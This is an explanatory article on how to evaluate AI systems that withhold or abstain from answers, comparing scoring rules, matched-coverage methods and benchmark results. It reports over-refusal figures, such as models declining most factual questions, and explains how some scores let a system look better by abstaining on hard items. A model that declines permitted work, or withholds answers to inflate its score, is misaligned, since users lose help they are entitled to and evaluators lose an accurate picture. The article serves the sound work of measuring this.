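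The effect is often smaller. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, excludes replies that its scorer can't read. If three such replies had counted as wrong, Claude Fable 5 would have scored 81.0% instead of 82.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have scored 73.7% instead of 74.3%.

Dropping refusals matters more when two versions of a model refuse at different rates. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares models before and after training for a warmer tone and drops refusals on three of its four tasks. On a set of 14,000 medical prompts, the original Llama-70B refused 633 times and the warm version 50 times. If the original refused the questions it was most likely to get wrong, dropping those refusals would raise its score by up to 4.5 points and exaggerate the harm done by the training. On a trivia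 dataset, the warm version refused more often, 80 times against 18, so any bias there would understate the harm.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every refusal, unreadable reply and missing output as wrong. This keeps the denominator the same for all models, so none can raise its score by abstaining on difficult questions. But the rule also penalizes some sensible responses. In one part of the test, the evaluators removed the images from questions that needed them, and some GPT-5 models were marked wrong for replying that the figure was missing.

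### Withholding falls unevenly across groups

A release policy can also change which people or situations the system serves. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a model could do well on average by relying on a misleading cue. For instance, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. The researchers grouped the examples in each dataset by correct label and cue, so patients with fluid but no tube or other device formed their own group. They then raised a single confidence threshold for everyone and tracked the accuracy of the released outputs in each group.

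Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model identifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system withheld more answers. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.

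The worst groups had many confident errors. A threshold releases these errors while withholding correct outputs that are less confident. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, raising the threshold improves accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and reduces it in a group that starts below. They also compared each policy with a reference that released the same numbers of right and wrong outputs, chosen without regard to group. The real policies did worse than this reference for the worst group.

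Training the models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst largely removed the problem. Withholding then improved accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels, which developers don't always have.

Jones and colleagues concentrated on accuracy and left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured coverage in three models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. They set a single threshold to release about 80% of outputs, and defined the coverage gap as overall coverage minus the lowest coverage of any group. They tried two confidence scores, the margin (the difference between the model's scores for its top two classes) and the maximum score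 (the top class's score alone).

| Waterbirds | Coverage gap with margin | Coverage gap with maximum score | Change in selective risk with maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | +2.3 points |
| LAION CLIP | 22.0 points | 4.0 points | +1.9 points |
| SigLIP | 15.6 points | 6.2 points | +1.5 points |

Changing the background behind the same bird changed the margin, so the margin partly measures whether the bird and background match. Using the maximum score gave more even results across the groups, but also more errors among the released outputs.

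That solution did not work on NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six settings. The maximum score raised selective risk in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and it did not narrow the coverage gap with OpenAI CLIP. Adding random noise to the margin would have done at least as well for that model on both the gap and the overall selective risk. Performance in the worst setting was not clearly worse than under a reference like the one Jones and colleagues used. The evidence since 2020 therefore supports the warning that withholding can be uneven, but the size of the effect depends on the data and the confidence score.

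Groups given the same limit on selective risk can still have different coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a group with a high error rate will receive fewer answers under such a limit. With a limit of 10% and a perfect confidence score, a system could release every output for a group on which it is 90% accurate, but only 56% for a group on which it is 50% accurate.

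People in the less-served group may then have to rely on whatever is available without the system. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when an AI adviser abstains, the human decision-maker must decide unaided, and that this happens more often for under-represented groups if the model is more uncertain about them. Uneven refusals can also affect research. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), on the use of language models to infer demographic group from names, expects refusals to be more common for ambiguous names and for some groups. A researcher who drops the refusals would then have a skewed sample.

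### What the higher rate does show

Users have better reason to trust an output from version 2 than one from version 1, because the share of wrong outputs among those released fell from 30% to 16.4%, and their number fell from 300 to 74. If mistakes have serious consequences, version 2 may well be the better product. But the higher filtered rate is not evidence that version 2 can solve more tasks or will deliver more correct outputs.

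Even as a measure of reliability, 83.6% is an average over released outputs, and the rate is much lower on hard tasks. Version 2 releases outputs for only one in ten hard tasks, and only 48% of those outputs are right.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and credit the release policy for gains that came from better outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of training language models to abstain came largely from better answers and much less from better decisions about when to abstain.

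### Telling a better system from a different selection

To separate the two causes, the developer can first score the old version on the tasks for which the new one releases outputs. In the example, version 1 already produced outputs for all 450 of these tasks. If they are typical of their groups, version 1 got 360 of the 400 easy ones and 25 of the 50 hard ones right, or 85.6% overall. Version 2 got 83.6% on the same tasks, so the developer would do better to keep version 1 and release its outputs only for those 450 tasks.

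This comparison can favour version 2. If the policy uses version 2's confidence, it selects tasks on which version 2 happened to do well, and version 1 gets no such advantage. The developer should therefore also score both versions on all 1,000 tasks.

| Tasks scored | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that each version released | 70% | 83.6% |
| The 450 that version 2 released | 85.6% | 83.6% |
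| All 1,000, counting only released correct outputs (yield) | 70% | 37.6% |
| All 1,000, grading withheld outputs too | 70% | between 37.6% and 92.6% |

The last row shows how many tasks each version can solve. The range for version 2 will stay wide until someone obtains and grades answers to the 550 withheld tasks.

If both versions withhold outputs, the developer can compare them on the tasks for which both released an output, but those tasks are also a selected set. Sharma and colleagues tested nine models and found 193 puzzles on which none had a failed call. Across all the puzzles each model had answered, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1%. On the 193 shared puzzles, they scored 76.7% and about 72.0%, so the lead shrank from 8.7 points to about 4.7.

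GPT-6.1 Sol had only five failed calls and Claude Opus 5.5 had one, so nearly all of the other 62 puzzles dropped out because other models had failed to answer them. The published figures imply that, on the dropped puzzles each model answered, GPT-6.1 Sol was right about 68% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 48%. The shared set left out the puzzles on which the two models differed most.

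## How can systems that answer different shares of the work be compared fairly?

Suppose one language model answers 5% of the questions in a test and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Zhang and colleagues use this example to show that you can't tell from the usual scores which model is better at deciding when to abstain.

| | Model that answers 5% | Model that answers 80% |
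|---|---|---|
| Filtered success rate | 99% | 90% |
| Yield | 4.95% | 72% |
| Generalised risk | 0.05% | 8% |

The 5% model has lower risk by either measure, and the 80% model has a far higher yield. Coverage alone could explain these differences. If the 80% model were limited to its most confident answers, covering only 5% of the questions, it might also get 99% of them right. The 5% model might be able to answer most of the remaining questions correctly, or none of them.

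An evaluator can compare two systems that answer different shares of the work by having both release the same share, having both answer everything, or estimating how the withheld outputs would have done.

### Releasing the same share from both systems

Comparing systems at matched coverage means adjusting them until they release outputs for the same share of tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this to compare models trained to abstain with models whose answers they filtered by a confidence threshold.

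A model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage, so Zhang and colleagues matched the other system's coverage to it. For example, if the trained model answered 2,000 test questions, they would rank the other system's answers by confidence, release the top 2,000 and compare the error rates. They broke ties at the cutoff randomly.

An evaluator can withhold answers that a system gave but can't release answers it never gave, so two systems have to be compared at the lower of their two coverages or below it. The system with the higher coverage needs a confidence score so that the evaluator knows which answers to drop. In the Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues, ChatGPT Astra got 54.0% right on the 31% of items it answered, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol got 29.1% right on nearly all of them. If Sol released only its most confident 31%, its accuracy on those items could be anywhere up to about 92%, depending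 on how well its confidence scores identify its correct answers. The published accuracy and abstention rates aren't enough to narrow that range.

Condessa and colleagues show that policies can also be compared fairly without matching their coverage. An evaluator can match the number of wrong outputs released and see which policy releases more correct ones, or match the correct outputs and count the wrong ones. The ranking holds however bad an error is, as long as withholding an output is never worse than releasing a wrong one. A hospital with a fixed limit on wrong diagnoses would learn more from matching errors than from matching coverage.

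Both systems also have to be tested on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues scored only the questions for which every method gave a usable answer, so their test set is a selected one. They did this because most of the unusable answers came from models before training, and counting those as wrong would have made their own method look better than it was.

### Better answers or better abstaining?

A trained model can have a lower error rate at matched coverage because it gives better answers or because it makes better choices about which questions to leave out. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula for the selective risk r at coverage c:

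r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

- r₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers every question.
- G_ans, or answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, minus the number of right answers that it turned into wrong ones, divided by the number of released answers.
- G_dis, or distinguishing ability, is the share of the withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong.

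The formula takes the starting model's total errors, subtracts those that the method corrected or withheld, and divides the result by the number of released answers.

In the 1,000-task example, r₀ is 0.4 and c is 0.5. Of the 500 outputs the policy withheld, 300 were wrong, so G_dis is 0.6. A filter doesn't change answers, so G_ans is 0. The formula gives 0.4/0.5 − 0 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2, which is the selective risk in the example. Withholding outputs at random would give a G_dis of about 0.4 and leave the risk at 0.4. If training had also corrected 30 of the released answers and spoiled 5, G_ans would be 25/500, or 0.05, and the risk would fall to 0.15.

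Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) on each of three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). For each combination, they also filtered the starting model's answers to keep the same share that the TruthRL model answered, using three confidence scores. The strongest score was semantic entropy, which they calculated by sampling ten more answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They treated a wide spread of meanings as low confidence.

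| Average over nine combinations | G_dis | G_ans |
|---|---|---|
| Filter using log-probability | 59.47% | 0% |
| Filter using self-verification | 74.84% | about 0% |
| Filter using semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

TruthRL was much better than the weakest filter at withholding wrong answers, but no better than the strongest. Its average risk was still lower than the strongest filter's (26.9% against 31.3%) because it answered questions better.

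Nearly equal averages can hide differences that matter, because the formula multiplies G_dis by (1 − c)/c. One point of G_dis changes risk by four points at 20% coverage but by only a ninth of a point at 90%. With Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where coverage was about 20%, TruthRL gave slightly better answers, with a G_ans of 1.19%. But its G_dis was about one point lower than that of semantic entropy, which was enough to make its risk higher, at 31.5% against 28.5%.

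If the advantage of abstention training comes from better answers, a developer could train a model only to answer well and add a filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". Their best filter was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. At matched coverage, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat two other abstention training methods, R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO by 9.4.

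TAPS's average advantage over TruthRL comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was about 5 points better. On the other two models, its average risk was 0.3 points higher. This suggests that TAPS matches TruthRL more than it improves on it, but TAPS has the practical benefit that the operator can still change the coverage.

A result at matched coverage also holds only for that coverage. In a further test on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL and withheld more of its answers. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination did about as well as TAPS at low coverage, and sometimes better, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's original coverage.

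### Making the system answer everything

G_dis scores an abstention using the starting model's answer, because the trained model gave none. If training taught the model the right answer and it abstained anyway, G_dis counts that abstention as a success. To find such cases, the evaluator has to get the trained model to answer.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two stages. The model first answers the question or says "I don't know". If it abstains, it must then give its best guess, which the evaluator grades. Because every question then has a graded answer, the evaluator can count all four outcomes (answered or abstained, right or wrong) and calculate how well the model chose when to answer.

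| Measure | Calculation | 1,000-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Error capture rate | withheld wrong ÷ all wrong | 300 ÷ 400 = 75% |
| Correct answer retention | released correct ÷ all correct | 400 ÷ 600 = 67% |
| Abstention informedness | the two rates added together, minus 1 | 0.42 |

Informedness is 1 if a system withholds all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and averages 0 if it withholds at random. It can be used to identify systems that look good only because they answer so little. When Zong and colleagues told Llama-3-8B that it could say "I don't know", it answered about 0.2% of the 14,267 questions in PopQA. It got 88% of those right, the highest filtered success rate in their main comparison, but its informedness was 0.006.

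Informedness still depends on coverage. A system that is right 60% of the time and ranks its answers perfectly scores 1 at 60% coverage, but only 0.67 at 40%, because it withholds a third of its correct answers. Zong and colleagues therefore matched coverage as well when they compared their prompt, also called I-CALM, with a simple threshold on the model's stated confidence. The prompt includes a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome and five principles, such as telling the truth.

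| PopQA | Coverage | Success rate, threshold | Success rate, I-CALM | Informedness, threshold | Informedness, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 0.482 | 0.444 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 67.0% | 67.8% | 0.328 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 0.275 | 0.490 |

I-CALM did much better than the threshold prompt with Llama, slightly better with Gemini and worse with GPT-5 mini. Part of Llama's gain in informedness may come from worse guesses, because an abstention counts as good if the guess that follows it is wrong. The published figures imply that Llama got 30.0% of all the questions right with the threshold prompt, counting its guesses after abstaining, but only 26.9% with I-CALM. If it had been right 30.0% of the time with both prompts, its informedness with I-CALM would have been about 0.39. The gain in Llama's filtered success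 rate doesn't depend on the guesses.

An evaluator who wants to measure only the models' factual knowledge can try to stop them from abstaining. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the organisation does this on Google's benchmark of 1,000 factual questions. When it asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The share of correct answers therefore depended partly on each model's tendency to guess.

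In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a short prompt after each question. The prompt opens with "This is a guessing game, not a test", and in it Epoch AI tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI chose the wording after trying nine instructions on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions that models declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the old scores.

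This amounts to matching coverage at nearly 100%, where the filtered success rate and the yield are almost equal. The result is good evidence of which model knows more facts, but no evidence of which abstains well. Google's own score for the benchmark includes abstention by taking the harmonic mean of the yield and the filtered success rate, but it can fall when a useful filter is added. In the 1,000-task example, the policy lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.53, even though wrong outputs drop from 400 to 100.

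### What forcing can distort

A forced answer may differ from the one the system would have given freely. In *I-CALM*, the original prompt already tells the model that it will give a best guess after saying "I don't know", so models may abstain more readily than in ordinary use, where an abstention ends the exchange. Epoch AI's prompt could lead a model to treat the test as a guessing game and take less care over questions it would have answered anyway.

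Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Moon first collected an answer to every question with a prompt that forbade abstaining, then let the models abstain and checked which of those answers they had withheld. When both answered the same share of questions, the models withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than a filter based on self-verification would have. But the results of comparisons like this depended on how Moon treated answers that differed between the two prompts. One of them also changed when Moon graded the answers with a fixed matching rule instead of a language model.

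The wording of a prompt can also change coverage. Moon found that adding one line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions with "Unknown" as a third option, and the models abstained on 34.5% of them. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" produced nearly as many abstentions. An evaluator who matches systems at a coverage level observed under one prompt may therefore be using a level that another prompt would not produce.

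When there are few possible answers, some of the withheld ones would also have been right by chance. Ling and colleagues removed the third option and asked the models again about the questions on which they had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they could reliably answer some of these questions and guessed at random on the rest, they could reliably answer about 32%, because 32% plus half of the remaining 68% makes 66%. Counting all 66% as wrongly withheld would therefore overstate the loss by a factor of about two.

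### Treating withheld outputs as missing data

Evaluators can't force some systems to answer. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes a hypothetical customer choosing between two image-recognition services. Each has a free version that sometimes abstains and a paid version that always answers. The customer can test only the free versions but wants to know which paid version is better.

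Choe and colleagues use the term "counterfactual score" for the result a system would have achieved without the option to abstain. This score can also matter for safety. If a partly automated car hands control back to a driver who isn't paying attention, what the car would have decided by itself becomes important.

An evaluator can treat withheld outputs as missing data, much as a statistician treats unanswered survey questions. If two conditions hold, the evaluator can use the released outputs to estimate the counterfactual score, which is the score the system would have received if it had released every output.

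- **Missing at random:** for a given input, the decision to withhold the output must not depend on whether the output is right. This holds automatically if the test data are independent of the training data, because the system decides without seeing the correct answer.
- **Positivity:** every input must have at least some minimum chance of release.

The first condition allows a system to withhold hard inputs far more often than easy ones. The evaluator can correct for that by using the hard inputs the system released to represent the ones it withheld.

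An ordinary threshold violates the second condition. It withholds every output below the cutoff, so nobody sees how the system does on those inputs. In the 1,000-task example, overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and testing the system on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

Occasionally releasing withheld outputs at random solves this problem. Suppose the system releases a random 10% of the 500 outputs it would normally withhold, and about 20 of those 50 are right. Each one represents ten withheld outputs, so the evaluator estimates that 200 of the 500 were right and that overall accuracy is 60%. With a sample of only 50, the overall estimate could be off by about seven points either way.

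The extra releases raise the number of wrong outputs released from 100 to about 130 and lower the filtered success rate from 80% to about 76%. Releasing 1% instead would add only about three wrong outputs, but an estimate based on five outputs would be almost useless.

Evaluators can check withheld outputs without exposing users to them. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals an agreed minimum share of its withheld outputs. They worry that vendors may otherwise use abstention to limit their liability, and cite as an example a US investigation of 16 incidents in which, by their account, Tesla's Autopilot handed control to the driver seconds before a crash.

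Real inputs rarely repeat exactly, so the evaluator also needs two statistical models. One predicts from the input how likely the system is to release its output, written p(x). The other predicts the score of that output, written m(x). Choe and colleagues combine them in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator, which averages this quantity over all tasks:

m(x) + (released ÷ p(x)) × (actual score − m(x))

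Here "released" is 1 for a released task and 0 for a withheld one. For a withheld task, the second part is zero, so the prediction is used unchanged. For a released task, the second part corrects the prediction by its actual error, scaled up to represent similar tasks that the system withheld. The two models' errors are multiplied together, so the estimate can be accurate even if each model is only fairly good.

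In a simulation with 2,000 inputs, Choe and colleagues compared two classifiers with true accuracies of 86% and 74%. Their filtered success rates were 86% and 81%, so counting only released outputs reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 5. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimator's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference 5% of the time, which is the expected rate. Intervals based on predicted scores alone missed it at least 64% of the time.

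Choe and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 kinds of object. Two systems used the same classifier with different confidence thresholds. The stricter system had 20 points less coverage and scored better on what it released, but the estimator correctly found no difference between the underlying classifiers. Both thresholds were deterministic, so the theory didn't guarantee this result. They say it occurred because the two systems happened to withhold similar images and had similar hidden scores on them.

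*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) offers another approach for systems that pass tasks to people. If evaluators can see the score that determines whether a task is deferred, they can use regression discontinuity, which compares tasks just above the cutoff with tasks just below it. This method doesn't require random release, but the result applies only to tasks near the cutoff.

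### Credit for being wrong where the system abstains

Condessa and colleagues combine the four outcomes in a measure called classification quality, the share of tasks on which the system either released a correct output or withheld a wrong one. In the 1,000-task example, it is (400 + 300) ÷ 1,000, or 70%, compared with 60% when the system releases everything. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) interprets this to mean that the system makes as many correct decisions as one that never abstains and is right 70% of the time. Evaluators can therefore use the measure to compare systems with different coverages.

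But a system also scores higher if more of its withheld outputs are wrong. Choe and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and 100 inputs. Both classifiers release correct outputs for all 50 easy inputs, and both release outputs for 10 of the 50 hard inputs and withhold the other 40. On hard inputs, the stronger classifier is right 80% of the time and the weaker one 60%, whether or not the output is released.

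| | Stronger classifier | Weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Filtered success rate | 97% | 93% |
| Counterfactual score | 90% | 80% |
| Classification quality | 66% | 72% |

The weaker classifier has the higher classification quality because only 24 of its 40 withheld outputs were correct, compared with 32 for the stronger one. It makes some sense to score the stronger classifier's policy lower for withholding more correct outputs, but a user would still be better off with the stronger classifier, which releases more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones at the same coverage.

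Condessa and colleagues designed the measure to judge release policies for a given classifier, and it works well for that purpose. When the classifier's outputs are fixed, a policy can improve its score only by releasing more correct outputs or withholding more incorrect ones. The measure works less well for choosing between classifiers.

### Choosing a comparison

| Question | Comparison | What the evaluator needs |
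|---|---|---|
| Which system makes fewer errors when both release the same share? | Matched coverage | A confidence score for the system with higher coverage |
| Did training improve the answers or the abstaining? | Zhang and colleagues' formula | The starting model's graded answers to all the questions |
| Which release policy is better for the same outputs? | Classification quality, or informedness at matched coverage | A grade for every withheld output |
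| Which system can do more of the tasks? | Forced answers | A system that will answer when told to |
| Which system can do more, if nobody can force an answer? | Counterfactual score | Some random release of withheld outputs |

A buyer who needs only the safest 5% of answers can use matched coverage to compare the two models from the start of this section. That requires confidence scores for the 80% model's answers and nothing more from the 5% model. A buyer who needs answers to 80% of the questions can't use the same test until someone gets the 5% model to answer another 75% of them.

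## What is a withheld output worth, and when is the filtered rate the right number?

Anyone who ranks systems by a single score also assigns a value to withheld outputs, even if unintentionally. That value is where a withheld output falls between a wrong output, worth 0, and a right one, worth 1.

| Score | Value of a withheld output | Releasing one more output helps if its chance of being right is above |
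|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (yield) | 0, the same as a wrong one | 0% |
| Right minus wrong, as a share of all tasks | 0.5 | 50% |
| Wrong outputs as a share of all tasks (generalised risk) | 1, the same as a right one | never helps |
| Filtered success rate | the system's current rate | the system's current rate |

To derive the last row, suppose a system has released n outputs and a share s of them are right. If it releases one more, with a chance p of being right, the expected rate becomes (ns + p)/(n + 1), which is higher than s only if p is higher than s. A system with a rate of 90% therefore lowers its expected score by releasing an output that has an 85% chance of being right. As the system improves, it gains more from withholding good outputs.

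OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, its benchmark of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others follow from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 points | −51 points |
| Filtered success rate | 46% | 24% |

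By overall accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. Out of every 100 questions, it gets two more right but 49 more wrong. It is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks the benefit of one right answer outweighs the harm of about 25 wrong ones. Few users would accept that tradeoff, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy places o4-mini higher anyway.

### SimpleQA's two rates and its F-score

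*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have a single short answer. A language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that the tested model gets right, which is the yield, and "correct given attempted", which is the filtered success rate.

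They also combine the two in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the pair. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted, it comes to

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts can reach the same score with only 19% of all questions right. The F-score therefore rewards caution to some extent, but Wei and colleagues, crediting Adam Kalai of OpenAI, point out a loophole. A model that is at least 50% sure of an answer always gains by guessing.

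The loophole is wider than that. By the same algebra, one more answer raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 15% likely to be right. The filter in the 1,000-task example lowered the harmonic mean from 0.60 to 0.53 because the withheld outputs were right 40% of the time, well above the threshold of 30% (half of 0.60).

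The choice of score changed the ranking of the 2024 models. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0, but it answered 60.8% of all questions wrong, compared with 36.1% for Claude. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right answers puts Claude ahead, at −7.2 points against −22.6 for GPT-4o.

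Wei and colleagues suggest a score without the loophole: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt, and a fixed penalty for an incorrect answer. With a penalty of 9 points, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did this. They caution that the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

### Telling the model the penalty

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and three colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, takes up this idea and proposes stating the penalty in the question itself. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t.

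| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, and the version published in *Nature* uses 3.

According to the paper, the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the real harm it does, which differs between users and uses, but even an arbitrary penalty can be fair if it is stated. If it is not stated, a cautious model ranks first under some penalties and a bold one under others, so the ranking depends on a penalty the models were not given.

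The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the proposal on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. It uses a simple filter in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system releases the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Each cell below gives the score without the filter and then with it.

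| Model | Accuracy, penalty not stated | Right minus wrong, penalty not stated | Right minus wrong, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The outputs are identical in the first two columns, and only the score for abstaining differs. The filter makes every model look worse in the accuracy column and better in the other, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded it.

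The middle column also shows that filtering raises the score under a penalty even when the model doesn't know about the penalty. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust. GPT-5's score without the filter rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the filter, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

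Stating that there is no penalty can matter just as much. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison of small models without instructions, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions and was less accurate than o4-mini, 16.0% against 20.6%. When they told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test had come from abstaining.

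Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, so a test that includes one is less like ordinary use. A model could follow a stated penalty well and still misjudge how much a mistake matters when no penalty is given.

### A current score with a penalty of one

The best-known score that subtracts wrong answers is the Omniscience Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index, which uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics and ranges from −100 to 100. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

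The current version of AA-Omniscience, which dates from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, and it now calls the result the Net Score. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three rankings, and each had a different leader at the start of November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

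The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Carbon and Fable 5.1 divided their answers.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Filtered success rate | 93% | 76% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (Net Score) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers about nine more correctly than Carbon and about 17 more incorrectly. It is therefore the better model if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, for instance because mistakes are easy to spot. Otherwise, Carbon is better. The Net Score uses a penalty of 1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight for every reader and so favors Carbon.

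Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate on the same page by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not right, including abstentions and partial answers. By that definition Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, although only about 22% of its responses were wrong. The measure also favors abstaining over answering correctly. If Fable 5.1 gave right answers to half of the questions on which it now abstains or answers only in part, its hallucination rate would rise to about 81%, because the number of wrong answers would stay the same while the denominator shrank.

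Artificial Analysis also counts these questions in its overall Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. At Carbon's current accuracy and hallucination rate, answering one more question instead of abstaining would raise the combined contribution only if the answer had a better than 58% chance of being right. At Fable 5.1's rates, even replacing an abstention with an answer certain to be right would leave the total almost unchanged.

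### The threshold rule

A fixed penalty leads to a simple formula for the value of a release policy. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give a correct answer 1 − τ points, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. This is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by 1 − τ, so it ranks systems in the same way. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

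p × (1 − τ) − (1 − p) × τ = p − τ

The system should therefore release the answer if p is above τ. Averaged over all tasks, the score becomes

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

The filtered success rate is one minus selective risk, so a system has positive utility only if that rate is above τ. Below τ, users would be better off if the system released nothing. Above τ, the margin over τ is weighted by coverage.

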